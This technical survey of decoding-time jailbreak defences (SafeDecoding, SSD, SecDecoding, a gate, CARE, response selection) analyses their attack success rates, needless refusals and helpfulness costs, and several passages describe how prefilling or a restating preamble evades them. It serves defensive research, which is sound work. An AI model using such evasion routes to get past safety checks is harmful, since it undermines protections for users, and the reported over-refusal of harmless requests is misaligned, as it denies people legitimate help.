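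The combination is only modestly safer than the copy, though. Over the four attacks, the copy let through 17 prompts and the combination let through 4, with more than half of that difference coming from PAIR. Their harm ratings are nearly equal. The copy scores 1.34 on PAIR and the combination 1.22, both score 1.08 on AutoDAN, and the copy does slightly better on DeepInception.

The gain in helpfulness is much larger, and extrapolation can't explain it. For example, on a harmless request the original model might give "Here" a probability of 60% and "I" 2%, while the copy, having become too ready to refuse, gives them 30% and 40%. At α = 3, "Here" scores −0.30 and "I" scores 1.16, so the rule favours "I" by a wider margin than the copy does. In general, if the copy ranks one token above another and the original model ranks them the other way round, any α above 1 widens the copy's gap between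 them.

Some other part of the procedure must therefore protect harmless requests, and there are two possibilities. One is the restriction to shared tokens. When asked about a wooden table, the original model may rank "Sorry" in the hundreds. If the two models' lists otherwise agree, they will reach five shared tokens long before that, so the program can't choose "Sorry", however probable finetuning has made it. But under a jailbreak, "I", "Sorry" and "As" are already near the top of the original model's list, so the program can still choose them.

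The other is the switch back to the original model after two tokens. The original model can still continue an opening such as "I'm" or "As an" with a helpful answer. If the finetuned copy wrote the whole response, it could turn the same opening into a refusal, and any damage that finetuning did to its longer answers would also show up. Xu and colleagues report no MT-Bench scores for different values of *c* and *m*, so it isn't clear how much each part contributes.

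If the restriction to shared tokens accounts for much of SafeDecoding's effect, then its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones comes partly from the original model's ranking of tokens, not only from the probability difference.

### Dolphin, Guanaco and refusals that don't hold

The results on three other 7-billion-parameter models are less consistent. Each cell shows attack success without SafeDecoding, then with it. The first two rows cover harmful requests with no jailbreak.

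| Prompts | Guanaco | Falcon | Dolphin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% → 2% | 80% → 18% | 90% → 66% |
| HEx-PHI | 37% → 1% | 55% → 16% | 89% → 51% |
| GCG | 98% → 18% | 90% → 8% | 96% → 24% |
| AutoDAN | 98% → 10% | 82% → 0% | 98% → 40% |
| PAIR | 72% → 6% | 72% → 12% | 82% → 64% |
| DeepInception | 100% → 2% | 96% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| SAP30 | 80% → 16% | 88% → 7% | 89% → 65% |
| Templates | 59% → 4% | 62% → 8% | 89% → 44% |

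Xu and colleagues describe the method as effective even on Dolphin, and it helps on most rows. But with the defence, Dolphin still answers most PAIR prompts and two thirds of the plainly worded AdvBench requests. On DeepInception, the attack success rate stays at 100% and the harm rating rises from 3.04 to 3.60. Several figures come from reused attack prompts that were built for Llama2. The paper marks these figures on only one side of each comparison (the defended side for Dolphin under GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR), so it is unclear whether the model faced the same prompts with and without the defence.

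Dolphin's results are roughly what the method would lead one to expect. SafeDecoding needs the original model to rank refusal-opening tokens near the top of its list, and a model trained by its developer not to refuse may not do so. Even when the program does pick "I'm", Dolphin then continues alone and has little tendency to turn that opening into a refusal. Xu and colleagues take the presence of refusals among the likely tokens as a sign that a model is aware of the attack. Whether or not that description is right, the defence works best on models that were already fairly close to refusing.

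Guanaco's attack success rate on DeepInception is only 2%, but its responses have an average harm rating of 2.54, compared with 1.08 for Vicuna under the same attack. Xu and colleagues print one of these responses, which phrase matching counts as a refusal. The prompt asks for a science fiction story in several layers whose characters plan a weapon for an assassination. Guanaco apologises and says that, as an AI assistant, it can't create a science fiction story with more than five characters, but it then offers a general overview of how the characters might discuss the weapon and starts on the first layer.

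The excuse has nothing to do with harm, and Guanaco can write about six characters. Vicuna gave a similar excuse when it was successfully defended against a PAIR prompt that presented the user's request as part of a video game about hacking. The response began with "As an AI language model", followed by a statement that it could not play video games, and only then a refusal on the grounds that hacking is illegal. In both cases, the model seems to have made up a reason to fit the opening. These are only two examples, but they are what we would expect if the method sets the opening and the original model generates a justification for it.

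Xu and colleagues list such reversals as a limitation and describe them as rare. Reversals can happen because, after the second token, the original model generates the response without the safety-finetuned model, and the jailbreak prompt it would have answered is still in its context. Phrase matching misses most of these cases, so the harm ratings are the better measure.

### Changing the settings

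Xu and colleagues varied α, *m* and *c* on Vicuna. Raising any of them lowered attack success and harm ratings until the curves flattened. They describe the method as insensitive to its settings once α is at least 3, *m* at least 2 and *c* at least 7. Their default for *c* is 5, so the main results come from just below that range.

The lists in the earlier example show how a small *c* can weaken the defence. With *c* = 1, the program stops at *k* = 2, where the only shared token is "Sure", so the response has to open with "Sure" whatever the value of α. With a larger *c*, the shared tokens also include "I" and "Sorry".

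The flat curve above α = 3 fits the arithmetic for harmful requests. But these tests measured only safety, so they would not have detected a rise in needless refusals. They support α = 3 as large enough for Vicuna, but it may already be larger than users would want.

In a further test, three original models shared one "universal" expert. Xu and colleagues finetuned Vicuna-7B on a larger set of refusals from several models, to cover their different phrasings, and used it in place of each model's own finetuned copy.

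| Attack | Vicuna | Llama2 | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 18% → 20% |
| AutoDAN | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 10% → 6% |
| PAIR | 4% → 0% | 4% → 2% | 6% → 8% |
| DeepInception | 0% → 2% | 0% → 0% | 2% → 6% |

The first figure in each cell is for the model's own copy, and the second is for the universal expert. Most pairs differ by one or two responses, so the two work about equally well. All three original models belong to the LLaMA family, whose shared vocabulary makes the subtraction possible. Falcon, which has its own vocabulary, is not in this test.

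Llama2 and Guanaco are each contrasted with a finetuned version of a different model instead of their own finetuned copy. Subtracting Llama2's probabilities from those of a finetuned Vicuna therefore captures every difference between Vicuna and Llama2, as well as the effect of finetuning on refusals. The defence still works, so the contrast doesn't need to isolate what safety finetuning changed, at least for blocking attacks.

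Xu and colleagues suggest that the universal expert sometimes does better because training on more varied data made it better at recognizing harmful requests. More training on refusals could also have made it refuse more overall. Helpfulness scores would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison covers only attack success and harm.

### Cause and effect

SafeDecoding's design is well suited to testing whether the first two tokens of a response affect whether an attack succeeds. The same model receives the same attack prompt and decodes greedily with and without the defence, which intervenes only in the choice of those two tokens. The defence reduces the success rate of GCG attacks on Vicuna from 100% to 4%, and the change in those tokens must be the cause. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between openings and outcomes, because the experimenters set the opening themselves.

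It is harder to tell whether the probability difference is responsible for the results, because the experiments lack a control that separates its effect from that of a fixed opening. Starting every response with "I cannot" would presumably also reduce attack success sharply. SafeDecoding clearly handles ordinary requests better than that would, since Vicuna kept an MT-Bench score of 6.63, but the restriction to shared tokens might be enough to explain this. A useful control would pick the shared token that most often opens a refusal, regardless of the size of the probability difference.

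In their poster, Xu and colleagues make the stronger claim that the method identifies harmful queries by capturing the shift in token probabilities between the two models. The paper reports no measurement of whether that shift separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

In the closest experiment, Xu and colleagues asked the safety-finetuned models to classify prompts as jailbreaks. On Vicuna, this reduced PAIR's success rate to 8%, but AutoDAN still succeeded 70% of the time and DeepInception 98%. When the same finetuned Vicuna responded to the prompts instead of classifying them, AutoDAN succeeded 8% of the time and DeepInception 0%. On Llama2, adding the classifier didn't change any of the success rates, and Xu and colleagues found that the model often ignored the instruction to classify and responded directly to the harmful request.

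The finetuned copy of Vicuna refuses many prompts that it fails to label as attacks. This is only weak evidence that it has a general habit of refusing, because small models are often bad at unfamiliar classification tasks, and finetuning on 72 refusals may have made this one worse at them.

The attack prompts also targeted the undefended models, so the results don't cover an attacker who knows about the defence. Such an attacker could ask the model to restate the question before answering, which would delay the choice between answering and refusing until well after the second token, when the original model generates text alone. Xu and colleagues expect new attacks on their method and propose to investigate choosing α and *m* at random for each response. Random settings would be harder to guess, but a fifty-token preamble would outlast any *m* small enough to keep the added computation low.

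## Later experiments: small model pairs, switches and whole-response selection

A prefilling attack doesn't need a preamble, because the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and the model continues from there. Wang and colleagues prefilled Vicuna with the first 20 tokens of harmful answers to 330 requests. The attack succeeded 68.8% of the time both without a defence and with SafeDecoding. SafeDecoding's finetuned copy has learned to refuse at the start of a response, but in this attack the model begins generating after that point.

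SafeDecoding has other weaknesses. It needs a finetuned copy of every model it protects, it can't pick a refusal that the original model ranks low, and it uses the same α whether the user asks for a recipe or for instructions to build a bomb. Later designs each try to remove one or more of these limits.

### One small expert for several large models

Wang and colleagues' Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) replaces the finetuned copy with a single small model. They finetuned TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, to break off harmful answers that have already begun, and used it to guide Vicuna-7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama2. The small model can come from a different family, but it has to share the large model's vocabulary.

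To avoid the slowdown from a second model, SSD uses speculative sampling, which works because a large model can check several tokens in parallel in about the time it takes to write one. The small model drafts a few tokens (three in SSD), and the large model computes probabilities for all those positions in one pass. The program keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that fails the check, replaces that one, and discards the rest. Ordinary speculative sampling checks the drafts against the large model's probabilities, so the output is what the large model would have written alone. SSD instead checks them against the combined values *p* + α(*p′* − *p*). Time per token fell by 29% on Llama2-13b and by about 10% on the two smaller models.

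Wang and colleagues first tried SafeDecoding's rule with the small model in place of the copy. On Llama2-13b, a large α badly damaged the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while a small α didn't stop prefilling attacks. This supports the conclusion that no single α worked for this pair of models. They describe the damage as over-refusal, but a maths score can't establish that, because TinyLlama is very poor at these problems and mixing in its probabilities would spoil solutions even if it never refused anything.

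SSD therefore switches between two modes. It starts with a low α (0.3 on Llama2) and an intersection much like SafeDecoding's, where candidate tokens must rank high in both models. If none of the large model's few most probable tokens is in the intersection, SSD uses the large model's top ten instead. The other mode takes the union of each model's top ten tokens and raises α to 0.8.

Suppose that, partway through a prefilled answer, the large model gives the next harmful word a probability of 95% and "I" almost none, while the small model gives them 5% and 90%. In the intersection mode, where α is 0.3, "I" would score 27% against the harmful word's 68%, and the intersection would probably exclude it anyway. In the union mode, where α is 0.8, "I" would score 72% against 23%, and the response would turn into a refusal. Both values of α are below 1, so on Llama2 SSD only averages the two models.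 On Vicuna, where α is 2 in the union mode, SSD amplifies the difference between them.

The match ratio determines which mode SSD uses. After every seven tokens, the program computes this ratio as the share of them that the small model drafted and the check accepted. If four or fewer of the seven were accepted, SSD switches to the union. The threshold then drops in steps while the mode stays the same, because the two models agree more as the text gets longer. Wang and colleagues found clearly higher match ratios on GSM8K than on prefilled harmful requests, particularly near the start of the output.

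This measures disagreement, though, and the models could disagree for reasons unrelated to harm. Maths problems and half-written harmful answers are also very easy to tell apart. A better test is XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama2-7b refused 20.0% of these without a defence, 20.8% with SSD and 28.4% with SafeDecoding, as classified by a judge model. On this evidence, the switch spares most harmless requests from added refusals.

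The next table gives attack success for 20 prefilled tokens.

| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | Large model finetuned directly | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 34.2% | 34.5% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Llama2-13b | 32.4% | 30.6% | not tested | 5.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 68.8% | 68.8% | 26.7% | 10.3% |

The small model gives Llama2-7b most of the protection that direct finetuning does, and it protects Vicuna better than direct finetuning. SSD is weaker than SafeDecoding against ordinary jailbreaks on Vicuna. It lets through 18% of PAIR attacks and 10% of GCG attacks, while SafeDecoding lets through 4% and 0%. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because TinyLlama's conversational style differs too much from Vicuna's.

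In their tests of the settings, raising α in the intersection mode from 0.4 to 0.6 gave the safer model more weight, yet prefilling attacks succeeded slightly more often (8.2% instead of 5.5%). They explain that the combined probabilities then agree with more of the small model's drafts, which keeps the match ratio up and delays the switch. The difference is nine responses out of 330, so it could be noise, but the mechanism is plausible for any design that measures risk with a quantity its own intervention affects.

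SSD lowered Llama2-13b's GSM8K score from 32.3 to 26.5, but that score measures word overlap with a reference solution, which is a poor way to grade maths. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026) counted correct answers instead in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*. With SSD, the share of problems solved fell from 81.5% to 69.1% for Llama3.1-8B and from 21.5% to 13.6% for Vicuna. They also found SSD to be a weaker defence, with 32.1% of the 20-token prefilling attacks on Vicuna succeeding, three times the rate that SSD's developers report. Shen and colleagues say they used the same setup for the small model, so the discrepancy is hard to explain.

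### Carrying the difference from two small models

SSD subtracts a large model's probabilities from a small model's, so its difference includes everything that the small model does worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, a separate group, take the difference between two small models instead, one of them a safety-finetuned copy of the other. They add it to the logits of a large model:

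$$z_{\text{new}} = z_{\text{large}} + \alpha_t\,(z_{\text{small, safe}} - z_{\text{small}})$$

Whatever both small models get wrong cancels in the subtraction. Mitchell and colleagues had transferred general chat tuning in the same way.

What SecDecoding adds is an α that changes at every token:

$$\alpha_t = 10\,\bigl(1 - e^{-10\,d_t}\bigr)\,e^{-0.05\,(t-1)}$$

Here *t* is the token's position in the response, and *d* measures how much the two small models disagree about a fixed list of "safety tokens". To compute *d*, the program adds up the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for every listed token that is reasonably probable in at least one of them. The list is mostly refusal words, but it also includes "Sure", "can", "but" and the comma.

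At the first token, a total difference of 0.5 gives an α of 9.9, a difference of 0.1 gives 6.3, and a difference of 0.01 gives 0.95. The last factor reduces these values to 61% of their initial size by the eleventh token and 37% by the twenty-first. Once α is practically zero, SecDecoding stops and the large model continues alone.

The adaptive α suppresses small changes from finetuning but greatly magnifies moderate ones, so it protects harmless requests better when finetuning has barely changed the small model's probabilities for them. In the earlier example of a harmless request, finetuning moved "I" from 2% to 12%, which gives a *d* of 0.1 because "I" is on the list and "Here" is not. If the large model started from the same probabilities as the small one, an α of 6.3 would multiply the weight of "I" by about 80,000 and make it almost certain. If finetuning had moved "I" only from 2%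 to 3%, α would be 0.95 and "I" would stay at about 3%.

That makes the finetuning data very important. Wang, Liu and colleagues used the same 36 harmful requests as Xu and colleagues, and added 18 harmless questions with answers that the small model had written itself. Training on those answers should keep the two small models' responses to harmless requests similar.

The table shows attack success averaged over seven attacks. The three larger or newer targets are uncensored versions, whose developers had removed most of their refusals.

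| Target model | No defence | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68% | 13% | 1% |
| Qwen2-72B, uncensored | 88% | 79% | 8% |
| Llama3-8B, uncensored | 63% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama3-70B, uncensored | 90% | 71% | 12% |

SecDecoding has no shared list, so an α near 10 can lift "Sorry" from far down an uncensored model's ranking. This probably explains the gap on the two biggest models, since SafeDecoding had the same trouble with Dolphin. The comparison somewhat favors SecDecoding, because Wang, Liu and colleagues say they didn't tune SafeDecoding extensively. Their version cut Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects, from 64.3 to 23.4, which is no better than guessing, so their finetuned copy was too damaged to represent the method fairly.

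A bigger problem is how the SecDecoding paper counts successful attacks. It uses phrase matching and lets the models write only 32 tokens, but SecDecoding is weakest after that point. The paper reports no harm ratings that would catch an apology followed by an answer. Even by this lenient count, DAN prompts, jailbreaks that circulated online, succeeded 28% of the time on Qwen2-7B and 44% on Llama3-70B.

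The helpfulness tests have a similar gap. SecDecoding left MMLU scores almost unchanged on every model tested, but the scoring program compared only the probabilities of the answer letters, so a tendency to open with "I cannot" would not lower the score. On open-ended instructions, where a refusal can lower the score, helpfulness fell from 4.38 to 4.27 out of 5 on Qwen2-7B and from 4.69 to 4.30 on Llama3-70B. There was no test with harmless requests that sound dangerous.

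One of their preliminary experiments provides a control that *SafeDecoding* lacked. They forced a fixed opening on the response to each of 100 jailbreak prompts, without using a second model. Starting with "I'm" cut attack success from 85% to 19% on Qwen2-7B and from 85% to 38% on Vicuna, while "As" barely helped Vicuna (83%). The opening word alone can therefore provide much of the protection these defences give.

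Transfer also works between model families, though less well. A Llama3 model with a billion parameters steered both Qwen2 models after the program translated its tokens into theirs, and attacks succeeded between 0% and 14% of the time. Sometimes the most likely refusal differed between the two families, and the adjustment then lowered the probability of both refusals. The paper also reports success on GPT-3.5, but the attack success rates without the defense in that table are identical to those for Qwen2-7B on all five attacks, which looks like a copying error.

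Running three models reduced SecDecoding's speed to 68% of normal on the 72-billion-parameter model and 32% on the 70-billion-parameter one. Speculative sampling raised the speeds to 151% and 100%. The printed algorithm for this faster version adds the difference to probabilities, not logits, so the safety figures may not apply to it.

### A gate with a memory

Shen and colleagues apply the correction only at some tokens. Despite the title of their paper, the "single neuron" is not a unit inside the language model. It is a running total kept outside it, which works like a textbook model of a nerve cell. At each token, the program runs the original model and a small safety-finetuned one and computes the gap between them, from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1 (no overlap). It shrinks the old total by a fixed fraction and adds the new gap:

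$$v \leftarrow \left(1 - \frac{1}{\tau}\right)v + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p'(x) - p(x)|$$

When *v* reaches a threshold, the program corrects the current token and resets the total. Suppose the threshold is 1 and τ is 2, so half the total leaks away at each step. A steady gap of 0.6 gives totals of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, which triggers a correction at the third token. A steady gap of 0.4 never takes the total above 0.8, so the program makes no corrections to the original model's output.

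The correction applies SafeDecoding's rule to the union of the two models' top tokens. Before answering, the original model rates the request from 0 to 10 for severity, for how directly someone could act on the answer, for attempts to evade safety rules, and for real-world targets. The program combines the ratings into one score, with most weight on severity, and sets α to 0.9 if the score is above 5 and to 0.1 otherwise.

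With α at 0.1, the small model has very little influence: under greedy decoding, only a token within about 11 percentage points of the original model's first choice can overtake it. With α at 0.9, the small model more or less determines the corrected tokens. The strength of the defence therefore depends mainly on how the original model rates the request, and a jailbreak rated 5 or below would leave the defence almost off.

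On Vicuna this combination did well against both kinds of attack.

| Attack on Vicuna | No defence | SafeDecoding | SSD | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 96% | 0% | 24% | 4% |
| PAIR | 76% | 4% | 28% | 6% |
| AutoDAN | 86% | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| 20 prefilled tokens | 67% | 67% | 32% | 4% |

With α fixed at 0.75 and no risk rating, attack success was still 8% or less on the three jailbreaks, so the rating mainly serves to spare harmless requests. It does so only partly. On FalseReject, a set of harmless requests worded to look harmful, the share of useful answers fell from 79.2% with no defence to 65.0% with the method on Vicuna, from 22.0% to 16.5% on Llama3.1-8B and from 60.0% to 45.1% on Qwen3-8B. These drops contradict Shen and colleagues' claim that their method reduces unsafe output without increasing false rejection, at least in comparison with no defence.

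The evidence that the gate needs to resemble a neuron is also thin. The neuron was compared with a gate based on a moving average, which let through 96% of GCG attacks with the threshold at 1. But the gap between two distributions is never more than 1, so its moving average practically never reaches 1 and the gate stays shut. With the threshold at 0.5, the neuron's advantage was much smaller. The moving average let through no GCG attacks and 14% of PAIR attacks, compared with none and 2% for the neuron.

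They also compared different experts for SafeDecoding. GCG attacks on Vicuna succeeded 92% of the time when the expert was TinyLlama, 46% when it was a copy of Vicuna finetuned on the data meant to teach late refusals, and 0% when it was a copy finetuned in the original way. Shen and colleagues take this as proof that the algorithm, not the data, explains their own results. The comparison also supports Xu and colleagues' warning that the expert has to be very similar to the original model, or the shared list stops containing the right tokens.

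Switching to a refusal mid-response can produce strange text. In one example from Shen and colleagues, an SSD response begins a harmful guide, breaks off partway through the first step, and then repeats the same apology until the output ends. They add a rule that stops the response soon after a refusal phrase appears. This makes the output more readable, but the user still sees the beginning of the guide.

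### Contrast only after an alarm

Hu and colleagues get round this by hiding the most recent tokens from the user. In their pilot study, they subtracted an uncensored model's logits at every token of every response. They gave the uncensored model a system prompt designed to elicit harmful answers, so the contrast mixed the effect of that prompt with the effect of finetuning.

In the full CARE system, the model writes normally into a 40-token buffer, and a guard model (a classifier of harmful text) checks the response every 20 tokens. If the guard model flags the text, the system deletes the buffer and rewrites it with the subtraction on, up to five times. At full strength, this reduced harmful responses to 4.57%, compared with 6.55% when the subtraction was always on. On quality, a judge preferred 49.6% of the responses to GPT-4o's, compared with almost none when the subtraction was always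 on.

With the alarm but no subtraction, quality was 58.3, so the contrast still lowered it by about 15%. About 12% of the undefended responses were harmful. If roughly that many responses were rewritten and they scored close to zero, they would account for most of the loss. The alarm would then have protected the harmless responses without making the contrast less destructive. However, low scores might not mean the text was damaged, since a judge may also mark down a fluent refusal.

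The contrast may be unnecessary in such a system. Hu and colleagues also tried refilling the buffer with the model's criticism of its own output. This gave 4.53% harmful responses and a quality of 56.0, without running an uncensored model. Even inserting an apologetic half-sentence and letting the model continue from it lowered the harmful rate to 6.1%, at a quality of 55.2. Finding the harmful passage with a guard model is most of the task, and comparing two models takes a lot of compute to do the rest.

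### Choosing among finished responses

A program can also use the contrast to choose between complete responses, without changing the probabilities. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, did this with models that reason before they answer. In deliberative alignment, a strong reasoning model, the teacher, receives written safety policies and produces a chain of reasoning and an answer for each training request. A smaller chat model then trains on this output without seeing the policies. Pathmanathan and Huang trained six small models on the output of seven teachers. They call each small model before this training the base model, although it was already a chat model.

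The trained models still gave harmful answers, but not consistently. When a request had drawn a harmful answer, often more than half of eight sampled responses to it were safe. The harmful responses also tended to have a lower average KL divergence from the earlier model, as if the trained model had reverted to the earlier model's behavior.

Pathmanathan and Huang therefore sample eight responses and pick the one on which the later model differs most from the earlier one. One version measures this difference by average KL divergence. The main version runs each response through both models and compares their hidden states (the lists of numbers a model computes internally for each token) at the last token, in the twelfth layer. It picks the response whose two states are least similar.

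The table shows percentage changes relative to taking a single response, averaged over models. For example, a fall of 28.2% would reduce an attack success rate from 50% to about 36%. DAN, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT are safety tests, where a fall is good. GSM8K and MMLU measure ability.

| Training stage and measure | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
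| Finetuned, hidden states | −28.2% | −31.3% | −35.4% | −7.6% | −11.4% |
| Finetuned, KL divergence | −19.1% | −17.0% | −31.9% | −29.8% | −36.4% |
| After reinforcement learning, hidden states | −21.9% | −35.3% | −48.0% | −5.3% | −9.7% |
| After reinforcement learning, KL divergence | +14.2% | +11.4% | −24.8% | −36.7% | −37.4% |

The version based on token probabilities, which is more similar to SafeDecoding, reduces the models' ability by about a third and, after reinforcement learning, makes two of the three safety results worse. Pathmanathan and Huang attribute this to the averaging, since only some tokens in a response matter for safety and the rest add noise. Maths presents a more basic problem, because moving away from the earlier model's solution gives no reason to expect a correct one.

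The hidden-state version is clearly better, but a loss of 11.4% on MMLU is more than the "minimal loss" they claim. They also report larger gains from using the best layer for each model and test, but they present these as an upper bound, and someone using the method wouldn't know that layer in advance. Llama Guard judged whether responses were harmful, but it had also filtered the training data and supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, so any blind spots it has would affect the results too.

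Choosing the response that the finetuned model was most certain of was much worse than choosing at random, and raised attack success by between 46% and 87% before reinforcement learning. Comparing the finetuned model with the earlier model therefore provides some information about harm that the finetuned model's certainty doesn't.

It is doubtful how general that information is. When Pathmanathan and Huang compared pretrained models with their ordinary instruction-tuned versions, the hidden-state measure changed attack success by at most 2.3%, and KL divergence did no better. Selection also did not help against PAIR, an attack that rewrites its prompt after each failure. With selection, PAIR succeeded 66% of the time on a small Llama model, compared with 68% without it. On Qwen2.5-7B, it succeeded 18% of the time in both cases.

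### The designs compared

The five studies use different requests, attacks and judges, so the percentages below can only be compared within a row. Arrows go from the result without a defence to the result with it, unless otherwise noted in the cell.

| Design | Source of the difference | When it applies | Cost | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Small safety-finetuned model against the large original | Every token, more strongly when the match ratio is low | One small model to finetune; 8–29% less time per token | Llama3.1-8B, 10 prefilled tokens: attack success 47% → 3% | Vicuna, PAIR: 80% → 18%; in the re-test by Shen and colleagues, 20 prefilled tokens: 67% → 32% |
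| SecDecoding | Two small models, one a safety-finetuned copy of the other | Mostly early tokens, in proportion to the disagreement | Three models to run; 32–68% of normal speed, or 100–151% with speculative sampling | Qwen2-7B, DeepInception: 100% → 0% | Uncensored Llama3-70B, DAN: 97% → 44% |
| Single-neuron gate | Small safety-finetuned model against the original | Tokens at which the running total reaches the threshold | Both models at every token, plus one risk rating per request | Vicuna, 20 prefilled tokens: 67% → 4% | Qwen3-8B, useful answers to harmless requests: 60% → 45% |
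| CARE with contrast | Chat model against an uncensored version | After a guard model flags the text | Guard checks, an uncensored model and an average wait of 58 tokens | Harmful responses: 12.3% → 4.6% | With the contrast always on, quality falls almost to zero |
| Whole-response selection | Reasoning-trained model against its earlier state | After eight complete responses | Eight responses, each run through both models | StrongREJECT, hidden states: attack success down 48% | DAN, KL divergence: attack success up 14%, with MMLU down 37% |

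## Independent comparisons: refusing harm against refusing everything

A model that blocks more attacks may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may just refuse more of everything. In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two effects for 28 defences and combinations of defences, including SafeDecoding. They call a general rise in refusals a "safety shift", and a wider gap in refusals between harmful and harmless requests "harmfulness discrimination".

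Most of their tests used LLaVA-1.5, an open model that takes images as well as text. They showed the model a request and asked whether it would comply or refuse, with the digits 0 and 1 standing for the two options. The refusal probability is the probability of the digit for refusing. They asked each question twice, swapping the digits the second time, and averaged the results in case the model favoured one digit.

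They then compared each defended model with the undefended one on two measures. The mean shift is the change in the average refusal probability, which they calculated separately for harmful and harmless requests. The distance change measures whether the defence moved the two groups further apart:

$$\text{distance change} = \text{Dist}(P^{\text{defended}}_{\text{harmless}},\, P^{\text{defended}}_{\text{harmful}}) - \text{Dist}(P_{\text{harmless}},\, P_{\text{harmful}})$$

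Here *P* is the distribution of refusal probabilities over a group of requests. Dist can be, for example, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. It is zero when the distributions are identical and largest when they don't overlap.

Suppose a defence raises the average refusal probability from 40% to 60% on harmful requests and from 10% to 30% on harmless ones. Both averages rise by 20 points, and if every request moved by the same amount, the two groups overlap as much as before. If the harmless average had stayed at 10%, the gap between the averages would have grown from 30 points to 50.

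Long and colleagues found that finetuning and decoding defences, the category that includes SafeDecoding, raised refusal probabilities for both harmful and harmless requests without necessarily widening the gap between them. System prompts that urge caution did the same. The gap widened when the model first described the image or stated the intention behind the request, then answered with that text in its context.

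This evidence is indirect for SafeDecoding, which works by making "I" and "Sorry" more likely than "Sure". When the answer is a digit, it can only act on "0" and "1". The measured shift therefore reflects finetuning's effect on how the model classifies a request, which may differ from its effect on the opening words of a response. Long and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated the method as a measure of the model's actual tendency to refuse. Across defences, the rank correlation between blocking rates in the classification task and in actual responses was 0.59, and the models refused somewhat more often when classifying. The text-only Llama-3.1-8B showed the same two patterns, so they don't seem to depend on images.

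### Actual responses from the image-and-text models

Long and colleagues also let the models respond to two benchmarks and counted refusals by phrase matching. Their version of MM-SafetyBench moves the harmful words from the text into the image, where models easily miss them. The other benchmark, MOSSBench, contains harmless requests that look alarming, along with clearly harmful ones.

| Model and defence | MM-SafetyBench: harmful blocked | MM-SafetyBench: harmless answered | MOSSBench: harmful blocked | MOSSBench: harmless answered |
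|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no defence | 6% | 98% | 14% | 97% |
| SafeDecoding | 8% | 97% | 31% | 94% |
| Finetuning | 20% | 95% | 50% | 88% |
| Cautious system prompt | 12% | 96% | 32% | 96% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, no defence | 10% | 97% | 30% | 96% |
| SafeDecoding | 12% | 96% | 42% | 93% |
| Finetuning | 13% | 98% | 49% | 88% |
| Cautious system prompt | 18% | 96% | 47% | 92% |

On MOSSBench, SafeDecoding blocks fewer harmful requests than finetuning, the other method that involves training, but it also refuses fewer harmless ones. It lowered the smaller model's answer rate on harmless requests by three percentage points. That is only about seven requests out of 240 and could be chance, though the larger model's rate also fell by three points. On the smaller model, a system prompt did about as well as SafeDecoding and didn't need a second model.

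Xu and colleagues found the opposite, with SafeDecoding blocking more attacks than its finetuned copy did alone. The difference probably comes from the training data. Long and colleagues finetuned on 5,000 ordinary instructions and 2,000 examples from SPA-VL, a dataset that mostly contains discussions of safety concerns. A copy trained to discuss a dangerous request may begin its response much as the original model does and become cautious only later. SafeDecoding uses the copy only for the first two tokens, so it would miss most of that later caution.

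They also finetuned the 7-billion-parameter model on VLGuard, a dataset that emphasises refusals. The finetuned copy blocked 90% of harmful MOSSBench requests but answered only 21% of the harmless ones. Using such a copy in SafeDecoding would have been a closer replication, but they don't report results for that.

Adding the cautious system prompt to SafeDecoding raised the share of harmful MOSSBench requests that the smaller model blocked to 54%, and lowered the share of harmless requests it answered to 87%. Long and colleagues expected a better balance from combining a defence like SafeDecoding with one that improves discrimination. But when the model used SafeDecoding and captioned the image first, it blocked 39% of harmful requests and answered 88% of harmless ones, which is worse than with the system prompt on harmful requests and hardly better on harmless ones.

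### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

Three studies from 2025 compared SafeDecoding with other defences on text models. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) built *AISafetyLab*, a toolkit of attacks and defences, and tested 16 defences on Vicuna-7B. They proposed no new defence, but some of them had helped develop defences in the test, including goal prioritisation, a prompt that tells the model to put safety first. *DETAM* (Li, Jiang and Wei, 2025) and *DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) each introduced a new method and compared it with SafeDecoding.

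Two of the three comparisons measured needless refusals on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. Li, Jiang and Wei added OR-Bench-Hard, a larger set of prompts chosen because they are difficult for language models. Arrows in the table go from the result with no defence to the result with SafeDecoding.

| Study | Model | Attack success | Needless refusals | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 61.2% → 31.3% | XSTest: 5.2% → 14.0% | Not reported |
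| Li, Jiang and Wei | Llama2-7b-chat | 46.0% → 1.8% | XSTest: 32.0% → 77.6%; OR-Bench-Hard: 92.3% → 99.5% | Prompts with all instructions followed: 29.4% → 22.2% |
| Li, Jiang and Wei | Vicuna-13B | 81.8% → 11.8% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Wang, Weng and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 82.1% → 10.7% | Not reported | MT-Bench: 6.77 → 6.61 |
| Wang, Weng and colleagues | Llama2-7b-chat | 23.2% → 1.2% | Not reported | MT-Bench: 6.89 → 6.17 |

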